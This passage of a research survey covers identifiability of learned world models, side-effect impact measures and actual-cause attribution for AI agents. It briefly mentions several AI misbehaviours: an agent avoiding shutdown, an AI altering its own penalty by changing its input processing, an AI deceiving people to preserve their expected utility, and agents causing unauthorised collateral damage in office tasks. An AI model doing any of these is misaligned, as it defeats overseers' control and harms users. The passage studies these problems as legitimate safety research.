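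The sparsest rotation provably recovers each latent variable up to order and sign, under two conditions besides linear recovery. The first is that no two variables have the same footprint, although footprints can overlap or lie inside one another. For example, lighting that affects the whole image can be separated from the position of one object. The second is that no exact cancellation hides a real dependency. DSReg minimises a smoother measure of sparsity than the one in the theorem because it is easier to optimise.

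Zheng and colleagues tested DSReg on encoders they had trained on images. It recovered the individual variables as accurately as a rotation fitted with the true labels did. With eight true variables, the two scores stayed within 0.001 of each other even when the encoder had 32 latent variables. Methods that used only the distribution of the latent variables left them mixed. When two variables had the same footprint, DSReg recovered the pair but could not separate its members. All these tests used simulated or rendered scenes, and DSReg has not yet run on a physical robot.

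DSReg gives the kind of recovery that HP verdicts need, but the guarantee for these world models assumes independent, normally distributed latent variables. It could cover the lever and the draught, but not the file, where A and S take only two values and SR depends on both. Klindt and colleagues list dependent latent variables as an open question for their theory. The results that use interventions allow latent variables to affect one another, so they are closer to what the file example requires.

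### Recovery theorems do not choose the mediators

All these theorems assume that a true set of latent variables exists, and concern whether a learner can recover it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* states that identifiability is about what we can recover from the evidence, "not about what entities exist". But the verdict about the file depended on whether the model included SR, the variable for the job's removal of the file.

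An encoder may not learn a separate latent variable for SR. On an ordinary day, SR = S ∧ ¬AR and AR = A, so A and S determine SR, and a separate variable would not improve the predictions. It becomes useful only if the training data include days when SR departs from its usual equation, for instance because another program had locked the file. Without such days, the learned model may be unable to represent the job's failure to remove the file.

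Klindt and colleagues tested what happens when the encoder has the wrong number of latent variables. When there were eight true variables, an encoder with fewer recovered only some of them, and an encoder with more did no better than one with eight. They could estimate the true number from how much the encodings varied in each direction. But this method counts the directions in which the data vary, so it would not count a mediator such as AR, which always equals A in the data, as a further variable.

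McDonald's condition of Evident Mediation would require SR, but only a person or program that already suspects such an event exists can apply the condition. A recovery theorem could then show that a latent variable matches SR, but not that a model without SR is incomplete.

### Which actions count as interventions?

In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) ask what makes a learned representation causal. A causal model predicts the results of interventions on its variables, but an experimenter performs actions in the world. To compare the model's predictions with the results of those actions, we need an interpretation, which is a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions.

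The model with A and R, for example, implies that the file would survive if something set A to 0. An administrator tests this by restraining the agent at noon. The job runs at five and the file is gone, so the model seems wrong. But its defender can reply that the administrator also changed R from 0 to 1, and that the model correctly predicts the loss when both variables change. The defender can always reply this way if an action counts as an intervention whenever its results match the model's prediction for that intervention.

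Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable requirements lead to this circular rule:

- If an action has the same results as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- An action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions we consider.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

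Together, these requirements allow every model that fits the ordinary data to pass every experiment. We have to give up at least one requirement to make causal models testable.

One option is to read actions as changes to single variables wherever possible. Restraining the agent changed A, so it counts as an intervention on A, and the model with A and R fails the test. The model with A and S passes because restraining the agent doesn't change S. Jørgensen and colleagues apply similar rules to total cholesterol. In their simplified example, a unit of the harmful kind raises a heart disease score by 2, and a unit of the other kind lowers it by 1. A model fitted to ordinary data with only the total predicts that an extra unit raises the score by 0.5. An action that adds a unit of the harmful kind falsifies this model, because the score rises by 2 instead.

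Another option is to accept only the simplest action that could carry out an intervention. This requires a measure of simplicity, and the choice of measure can determine whether a model is valid. In one example, a person can go to any of three places on the left or three on the right, and the places have different rewards. A model with variables only for the side and the reward is valid if the simplest way to go left is to choose one of the three places at random, but invalid if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, because that always leads to the same place.

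They therefore define a causal representation relative to an interpretation and a set of interventions. A representation is causal if some causal model of it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts, under that interpretation, as one of those interventions. Many representations can qualify, including trivial and useless ones such as a variable that is always 0. Under this definition, one can show that a learned model's variables correctly predict the results of specified actions, but not that they are *the* true causal variables.

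Identifiability only partly supports the claim that a learned world model contains the true causal variables. If every possible action changes just one of the true variables, a renamed and rescaled copy of them is as good a causal representation as the original. But this assumption must hold for every action anyone might take, including those that never occurred in training. If an agent learned its model of the drive while administrators changed one program at a time, the model may fail when a new administrator suspends the agent and the job with a single command.

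The choice of actions also affects which models of the file we can tell apart. If administrators can only restrain the agent or cancel the job, the three-variable and five-variable models make the same predictions about whether the file survives, but they give different causes for its loss. To represent locking the file against the job, a model needs a variable such as SR. An engineer who wants to use a learned model for HP verdicts should therefore also test it with actions that interfere with the mediators.

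### What must a capable agent have learned?

The theorems so far have been about training methods. Another approach is to infer from an agent's performance what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. These changes are interventions on the environment's variables, so the theorem takes the variables as given. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the conditions that determine its payoff, as when a diagnosis leaves the disease unchanged. The theorem therefore does not cover decisions such as deleting a file, which can alter those conditions.

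In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent fully observes the current state. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.5, it achieves each goal at least half as often as the best agent could.

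They show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The procedure repeatedly offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent usually takes the way that is more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals something about the probabilities. By varying the alternatives, the procedure arrives at an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with

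|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent performs as well as possible, and at most about 0.14 if δ is 0.5. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned a fairly accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length.

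The theorem's relative error can be large for rare transitions, so an agent may know little about unusual events such as a locked file. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any transition probabilities. The theorem also shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. The original result requires the agent to observe its environment completely, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment.

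The theorem's main limit for actual causation is that it starts from a given set of states. It recovers how likely each state is to follow another after a given action, but not how to divide a state into variables. If two variables change within the same step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

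If each step in the file example lasts a day, the transition probabilities show only that the file is gone by evening whatever the agent does. If each step lasts an hour, they also show that the file would have survived until five without the agent's deletion. An agent could be equally competent at goals defined over whole days with either step length.

### Testing trained models

Researchers often study a trained network with a probe, a small model trained to read some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that this can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. For example, a flexible probe could read S perfectly from an encoder that had learned A and R, because S follows from them. That would not show that the network has a separate variable for the job. A more direct test is to change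 the internal activity and check whether the agent behaves as if the world had changed. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that no one has specified in advance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that even if those features are easy to interpret, other sets might fit equally well.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use a test they call an inductive bias probe. They give a trained model a small amount of data from a new task and observe how it extrapolates. If the model has learned the true state of a system, its extrapolations should follow that state. In their main example, they train a model on planetary orbits and test whether it generalises in line with the forces in Newton's theory. They also test models on Othello and lattice problems, where the true state is known.

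The orbital models predicted trajectories well but did not apply Newtonian mechanics to the new tasks. They behaved as if they had learned separate shortcuts for each task. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on the probe performed better when fine-tuned for tasks that depend on the underlying state.

The orbit result shows that accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model has learned the right variables, as the lever and draught examples suggest. It is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, because predicting the next point of an orbit is a single task, while the theorem concerns agents that succeed at many goals with several steps.

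The probe also needs a reference model to compare the learned model with. Physicists can supply one for orbits, and the rules of Othello provide one for that game. But nobody has a complete one for a shared drive whose administrators have not listed all its scheduled jobs, so a learned model could pass every available test and still leave out the job that matters.

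## Which variables have impact measures used?

Designers of impact measures had to choose variables to describe an agent's effects well before anyone tried to identify causes from learned world models. Some listed the variables by hand, some scored what the agent could still achieve, and some left the choice to training. Most measured how much the world differed from how it would otherwise have been, and few tried to work out what the agent had caused.

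### Reward minus deviation from a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state after the agent's action, s′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β is a weight. The baseline is only a reference point for measuring change, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, and not a standard of good performance.

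Designers have mostly used three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted, and the stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

In the deleted-file example, the starting-state baseline includes the file, so its absence in the evening counts against the agent even if only the job deleted it. This gives the agent a reason to stop the job. Under the inaction baseline, hourly checks find a deviation from one to four o'clock but none from five onwards, because by then the job would have deleted the file anyway.

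The deviation d compares two states, so it needs a description of them. Two rooms never match if the description includes every atom, but they always match if the only variable is whether there is a room.

### One vase, three descriptions

Suppose a robot has to cross a living room to its charging dock. The short route earns a task reward of 10, but the robot knocks over and breaks a vase. A detour earns 9 because it takes longer, and on the way the robot pushes a curtain aside and lets in the sun. If the robot does nothing, the vase stays whole and the curtain stays closed. Let β be 5. This example leaves out the robot's position, which is the same at the end of both routes.

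A coarse description has three yes-or-no variables: whether the vase is whole, whether the window is whole and whether the plant is upright. The deviation is the number of variables that differ from the baseline.

If the variables are pixels, the deviation is the share of a camera's 10,000 pixels that differ. The vase takes up 200 pixels, and the sunlight changes 4,000.

When the description is learned, an encoder summarises each image in one number. Brightness varies most across the training images, so the encoder learns brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sunlight raises this number by 0.4, and the vase has no effect on it.

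| Description | Deviation, short route | Deviation, detour | Total, short route | Total, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Pixels | 0.02 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 7 |
| Learned | 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 7 |

The robot spares the vase only under the coarse description. Under the other two, the short route has both the higher reward and the smaller deviation, so changing β can't save the vase. The coarse description works because somebody thought to include the vase. If the list had included the curtain instead, the robot would have broken the vase under that description too. Proving that the encoder had recovered brightness exactly wouldn't help either.

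### Variables that people list

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a very long list. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is a weight. They start from the difficulty that every action changes something. An AI that gives an undecided voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits might even swing a close election, and they think this should not count as high impact, because all sorts of small things could have swung it.

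They therefore describe the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. The list has to leave out anything too closely tied to whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use. If V is the list of values, X means that the AI is switched on, and ¬X means that it is not, one version of the penalty is

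R = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|.

In the file example, R is 0 if the only variable is G (whether the file is gone by evening), because the file will be gone either way. If the variable is instead H (the hour at which the file disappears), R is 1.

The formula can give a smaller R when unrelated, noisy variables are added to the list, even if the AI's effect stays the same. Suppose the AI is certain to break a vase that would otherwise stay whole. With the vase as the only variable, R is 1. Adding ten unrelated variables that behave like fair coins lowers R to 1/1,024, because each full list of values then has a probability of at most 1/1,024. With billions of noisy variables, the penalty would almost disappear. Half the sum of the differences over all v would avoid this, since it is 1 in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of their maximum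 could work, but they report no experiments with any version.

Even a variable chosen with the right concern in mind can be too coarse. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It has a reason to pick the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release only oxygen. Like total cholesterol, the mass of waste combines things that have different effects.

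### States that the agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid lists of features. Their measure, relative reachability, asks how many states the agent can no longer get to. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't, and in the discounted version it is smaller the longer the trip takes. The deviation is the average loss over all states s in the set S:

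d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

This measure doesn't penalize the open curtain, because the robot can close it again. Suppose the vase is either whole or broken and the curtain either open or closed, which makes four states. The robot can still reach all four if it does nothing or takes the detour, so the detour's deviation is 0. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so the deviation is 0.5. With β at 5, the short route now scores 7.5 and the detour 9.

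However, the average depends on how finely the description divides the states. Suppose it distinguishes 99 arrangements of the shards, and the robot can push the shards from any arrangement into any other. The vase then has 100 possible conditions, including intact, and the curtain has two, which makes 200 states. Breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable, so the deviation is 0.01 and the short route scores 9.95. The robot breaks the vase unless β is above 100. If the description leaves out the vase, breaking it doesn't make any states unreachable.

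The experiments, now eight years old, took place in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds of squares. The agent's table of states had a separate entry for every layout it had met, so nothing in the world was missing from the description. On a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 the best possible, Krakovna and colleagues found the following:

- In a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, because the agent took a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it. With either inaction baseline it came close to 1.
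- In another world, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt that would have broken it. With the inaction baseline and discounted reachability, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, and scored 0. The stepwise baseline removed that incentive.
- In a third, the agent had to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner. A penalty for making the baseline state unreachable scored 0, because pushing the box in any direction already incurred the maximum. Relative reachability came close to 1.

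These are good tests of the baseline and the form of d, but poor tests of the variables, because the designers supplied a complete description. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is not practical beyond gridworlds, because it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other state. They suggest using a set of representative states, but someone would have to choose them.

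### What the agent could still achieve

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N besides its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best to earn that type. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

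Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where λ is a weight and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The penalty covers gains as well as losses. Otherwise an agent that avoided being switched off would pay nothing, since staying on only improves its ability to earn rewards. Relative reachability is a special case with one auxiliary reward for each state, if only losses count.

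Turner and colleagues created each auxiliary reward by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. They used 30 of these rewards by default, but five were enough to stop the agent from wedging a box in a corner. They suggest that such a side effect usually reduces the agent's ability to achieve many unrelated goals, including the goal that the designers should have specified.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds: the box, a pacing human to avoid, an off-switch, the vase on its belt and a moving pallet to leave alone. A version that planned ahead with a perfect model passed all five. Relative reachability failed with the off-switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to its counting only losses, and they expect that it would also have passed if it had used their choices for both. So the results don't show that goals are a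 better basis for an impact measure than states.

Measures that use random rewards also depend on how the states are described. In a simplified version for the living room, without discounting or scaling, the value of an auxiliary reward is the highest reward available in any reachable state. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. With four states, breaking the vase reduces this average from 4/5 to 2/3, a loss of about 0.13. With the 200 states that distinguish the shards, it falls from 200/201 to 198/199, a loss of about 0.00005. In a description that fine, the robot can nearly always find another state with a reward almost as high as that of a state with a whole vase.

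Turner and colleagues also describe a less random way to choose auxiliary goals. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep what it learned about each as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The agent would then be penalized for breaking vases, making messes or damaging the widget machinery. That seems more promising for a real workplace, but the designers choose what to protect when they choose the training tasks.

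### An auxiliary reward from a learned encoding

In larger worlds, an agent can't learn a separate random number for every state. SafeLife is a test suite built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley presented the suite in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) as a benchmark for side effects. They judged that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before either could work in worlds of this size.

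In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility there with a learned description. The agent first moved at random and collected 100,000 images. An encoder learned to compress each image into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation. It then trained on its task with the penalty. They compared it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that used the task reward alone.

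| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones spawn at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Nobody told the agent which cells mattered, so this is evidence that a learned description can help. The result is hard to interpret, though, partly because nobody knows what the single number represented. Side effects mostly increased when the encoder produced more numbers or when the agent had four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one, although more rewards had helped in the gridworlds. Replacing the encoder with a random weighting of the image's pixels cut side effects by 48% in the task with spawning cells but did little elsewhere. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns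 reduces the value attainable under almost any reward, so nearly any auxiliary reward would work. They measured performance in the same worlds where the agents had trained.

The score in the table uses a variable that people chose, the green cells. It compares those present at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife averages over further steps after the episode so that the patterns can settle. In two of the tasks, a crude penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state did better on side effects than the learned reward. Those worlds changed little by themselves, so this penalty was nearly the same as the score. When cells spawned at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

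Measuring deviation directly in a learned space is also risky because distances there may not match physical ones. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) searched 10,000 recorded steps in each of several simulated environments for actions close to the real one that the model scored as a better fit to what had happened. It found many, including some that would have led to a different physical outcome. *Do-JEPA* (2026) trained a world model to predict the effects of actions more accurately in its own latent variables. When the researchers translated those effects into how far a block had moved, the improvement held for situations like those in training, but the error was 3% higher on held-out cases where the action affected the block. A penalty that used these distances would have the same weakness, though neither paper proposes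 an impact measure.

A learned description can also change after the designer has checked it. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an AI might alter R by changing how it processes its inputs. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system may benefit from changing its features to predict better, and that the designer would then no longer control how fine-grained those features are.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

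Recent work keeps the comparison with a baseline and changes what it compares. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has the agent imagine how well it could do under other rewards, compares acting with not acting at each step, and penalises only changes for the worse. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary rewards with arbitrary scoring functions, so the choice of variables becomes a choice of scorers. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's utility is

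Rₜ(a) = Yₜ(a) − β · HR(Xₜ; a, a′),

where Yₜ(a) is the outcome of action a in situation Xₜ, and HR is the rate at which a does harm compared with a reference action a′. The outcome Y decides what can count as harm. If Y is whether the user has the file in the evening, then deleting it at noon harms nobody when the job is certain to run.

For agents that use software tools, people are again writing the description themselves. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, though *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) explicitly defines what the user has authorised in each of 201 simulated office tasks and counts any other change as collateral damage. Across 11 frontier models, collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of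 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it was still 8.4% for traps in which the request was clear.

An authorisation boundary makes the file case simple. The deletion counts against the agent if the user did not authorise it, regardless of what the job would have done at five. But somebody has to draw the boundary for every task, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

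### Is the state of the world the wrong thing to measure?

Alexander Turner, the first author on both attainable utility papers, thinks the search for the right description of the world is a mistake. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), published under the name TurnTrout, he argues that impact happens to agents and not to the world. Jumbling stars that nobody can reach would be an enormous change of state, but it wouldn't matter to us. If impact were a distance between states, he reasons, our sense of it should change whenever we learn to describe the world differently. But a $20,000 bonus feels equally important whether or not the recipient knows what matter is made of.

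Impact measures based on the distance between states can rank effects wrongly. When states were described by their pixels, a robot broke a vase to avoid moving a curtain, and no weight on the measure could prevent this. A measure based on what someone can still do correctly ranks breaking the vase as the larger impact, without needing a list of valuable objects.

But a goal has to be defined over some set of variables. In a reply to the post, johnswentworth points out that utility is a function of variables in someone's world model, not of the world itself, and that those variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. An AI could preserve these people's expected utility by deceiving them, and it is unclear what preserving their real utility would mean. Turner agrees that this is a problem and says that the formal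 definitions are not yet good enough to use as an explicit objective. He also allows that a description can't be ridiculous, such as one that treats everything as a single state. It has to be able to represent what people care about. The learned description of the living room does not meet this requirement, and neither does any auxiliary reward defined over brightness alone.

So the designer still has to choose variables, in the form of auxiliary rewards. Lindner and colleagues similarly conclude that the designer can express what matters through the value functions, but that how to specify them is still an open problem. Another commenter, riceissa, objects that an AI would need a detailed grasp of human values and concepts to know what has a high impact on people. Matthew Barnett replies that the requirement is less strict than it seems, since a slightly wrong auxiliary reward should do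 much less damage than a slightly wrong objective.

The experiments give Barnett some support. None of the auxiliary rewards in SafeLife referred to green cells, yet a single reward was enough to protect many of them. To protect the vase, an auxiliary reward has to depend on something that breaking the vase changes, but it doesn't have to refer to the vase itself. Meeting this condition is easier than listing everything valuable, although nobody can check it for objects they haven't thought of.

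Turner's theory is about how much a change matters to people, but the penalty in his method, attainable utility preservation, measures what the agent itself could achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that this method and a related one based on future tasks both protect the agent's own future options. An agent that would never need the user's file for any of its auxiliary goals loses nothing by deleting it.

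### Comparing outcomes without finding causes

Nearly all these measures compare what happens if the agent acts with what happens if it doesn't. In causal-model terms, they apply a graded version of the but-for test to whichever variables the description contains. Armstrong and Levinstein compare conditional probabilities, but note that a causal comparison might be preferable. In their set-up, random noise decides whether the AI starts, so the two comparisons should give the same result as long as the noise affects nothing else. The HP definition can hold a fact such as "the job did not remove the file" fixed while removing the agent's deletion, but none of these measures does.

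A penalty that depends only on G avoids one of the problems with HP verdicts. It is the same whether the model includes SR, the variable for the job's removal of the file, or N, whose inclusion made the job the cause and excused the agent. Both models are conservative extensions, so they give the same value for G without the agent's deletion.

The protection disappears if the penalty counts every variable in the model. In the five-variable model, leaving the file alone would change AR from 1 to 0 and SR from 0 to 1, while G would stay at 1. A penalty that adds up the differences therefore gives the agent two points for AR and SR, plus any for the command itself, although the outcome is the same. Each further mediator that responds to the agent adds another point.

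Measures based on reachability can also give a partial penalty for causing a loss early. The stepwise version by Krakovna and colleagues lets both worlds run on without further action and gives the state k steps later a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose each step is an hour and the agent could copy the file to safety at any time before five. Deleting it at noon takes away that possibility for five hourly steps, so the penalty is

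(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) = 1 − γ⁵

times what it would be for a file that no job was due to delete. That is 41% if γ is 0.9, but only 5% if γ is 0.99. An actual-cause verdict can't be partial in this way. It is a sensible compromise between charging the agent in full and not charging it at all, but the size of the charge depends on a number that the designer may have picked for other reasons.

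In other cases the comparison results in no penalty for an agent that most people would blame. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. The spill has the same structure as the deleted file, with the crash in place of the job. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

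Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to handle the case where the agent rescues the vase from the belt and then puts it back. They would identify the variables that depend on the goal and stop the agent from interfering with those, so that it does not undo the consequences of its task. The agent should still be free to undo other changes, such as leaving a door open on the way. They left this for future work, and it requires knowing only which variables generally depend on which, not which event caused which.

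The comparison also fails when several agents act at once. If two agents delete the same file at the same moment, neither agent is penalized under the inaction baseline, because if either had done nothing, the other would still have deleted the file. The modified HP definition would at least count each deletion as part of a cause. Armstrong and Levinstein see a similar danger in a series of low-impact AIs that together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but describe this as a patch for one problem that doesn't guarantee there are no others.

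## How do current methods trace an outcome to an AI agent's actions?

Impact measures mostly compare the world with a baseline, without identifying what caused the difference. Other methods look for the actions that caused an outcome. Some search a given causal model for causes under the Halpern-Pearl (HP) definition, some train neural networks to find causes in simulated environments, and some examine the logs of a team of agents that failed at a task. In each case, someone chooses the variables before the search begins.

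### Searching a model for HP causes

Under the modified HP definition, a search for causes can change each variable, freeze it at its actual value or leave it alone. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 3ⁿ combinations. The five-variable file model has four variables besides G, which gives 81 combinations, while 50 variables would give about 7 × 10²³. Identifying HP causes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large model.

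Earlier exact programs needed the full equations and worked only with yes-or-no variables. The basic algorithm in *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) requires less: the user supplies the variables, their possible values, an oracle and a heuristic. The oracle is a procedure, such as a simulator, that shows whether the outcome still happens under a given intervention. The heuristic estimates how close an intervention comes to preventing the outcome.

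The algorithm starts with interventions on single variables. It keeps the most promising ones that have not prevented the outcome, extends each by changing or freezing one more variable, and repeats. When an intervention prevents the outcome, the changed variables are a candidate cause, and the algorithm discards any candidate that contains a smaller cause. In the file example, it would find the agent's deletion in the second round, when it sets A to 0 and freezes SR at 0.

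A second algorithm also needs the causal graph and works backwards from the outcome. It would start with G's two parents, AR and SR, and find that the file survives only if both are 0. Holding SR at 0, it would identify AR = 1 as a cause. It would then move to AR's parent, still holding SR at 0, and identify A = 1 as another cause. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version of the algorithm finds all the HP causes. This took about 1.2 seconds in a model of ten attackers trying to steal a computer's master key.

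Another test used 300 small random models to measure what happens when the graph is wrong. Adding false arrows only made the search slower. But removing up to one parent from each variable cut the share of models with a fully correct answer from 100% to 40%, and removing up to two cut it to 14%. In the file example, the search fails if the graph lacks the arrow from SR to G. It tries AR alone, the job removes the file, and the search ends without finding any cause.

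Reyd and colleagues could not test their algorithms on a real system because they know of none that anyone has written down as a causal model with known actual causes. The algorithms also don't check whether the variables are suitable. Given the model with N instead of AR and SR, they would return the job as the cause.

### Causes in simulated environments

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, it helps to know when the agent's action actually affected an object. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that the usual definitions of causation can count too many things as causes. In one example, a pusher at position 49 moves two units to the right and pushes a block from 50 to 52, while an obstacle sits far behind them at position 20. The obstacle's position is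 a but-for cause of the block reaching 52, because an obstacle directly in front of the block would have stopped it. By this test, nearly everything in a room full of objects would be a cause.

They divide the possible states into regions, in each of which the outcome depends on only some of the variables. The best division is the one that minimises

Σ (states in the region) × (variables that matter there).

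The obstacle's position is a cause when the obstacle blocks the path, but not when it is far away, because then only the pusher matters. This approach serves the same purpose as a normality ordering without requiring anyone to write one, but it treats all states as equally likely, so how the variables divide up the world still affects what counts as normal.

For larger environments, the researchers train two neural networks together. One selects a few variables for each state, and the other predicts the outcome from only those variables. In a block-pushing simulation, the method misidentified causes 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the best of three earlier methods. In a simplified version of Breakout, the figures were 3.6% and 10%. The researchers supplied the variables, such as the gripper, the block and each obstacle, and took the correct answers from the simulator's record of which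 objects interacted.

A successor, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, asks a simpler question: would the target have behaved differently if the other object had been absent? Object i interacts with object j in a given step if

p(next state of j | actual state) ≠ p(next state of j | same state without i).

The researchers trained a network to answer this question using recordings in which some objects are missing. They used it to pick out experiences in which the agent had affected its target, and report that agents then learned up to four times as efficiently. This method also starts from a state already divided into objects.

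This test checks only one step ahead, so its result in the file case depends on the length of a step, as the transition probabilities did. With hourly steps, it finds that the agent interacted with the file and the job did not, without using a variable for AR or SR. With daily steps, it finds no interaction.

### Which agent made the team fail?

Language-model agents often work in teams, where one plans, another searches the web and a third writes code. When the team gets a task wrong, its developers want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. The variables come from the log of each failure, one for each agent's turn.

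Here, an error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and the right answer is the earliest decisive error. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them before discussing the doubtful cases.

This looks like the but-for test, but the result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions, while *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lets the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. Suppose a team has to keep our file until evening, and the job is one of its members. If we correct the agent's deletion at noon and let the run continue, the job deletes the file at five, so the agent's error is not decisive. If we also correct the later steps, the file survives and the agent's error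 is decisive. The two definitions therefore give different results for the same log when a second cause would have produced the same outcome, which is the kind of case that makes actual causation hard.

In the original tests, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Scores have since risen substantially. The table gives the percentage of decisive steps that each method found without access to the task's correct answer. The short logs have at most 10 steps and come from automatically generated teams, while the long ones have up to 130 and come from a hand-built team.

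| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o (2026) | 50.0 | 32.8 |
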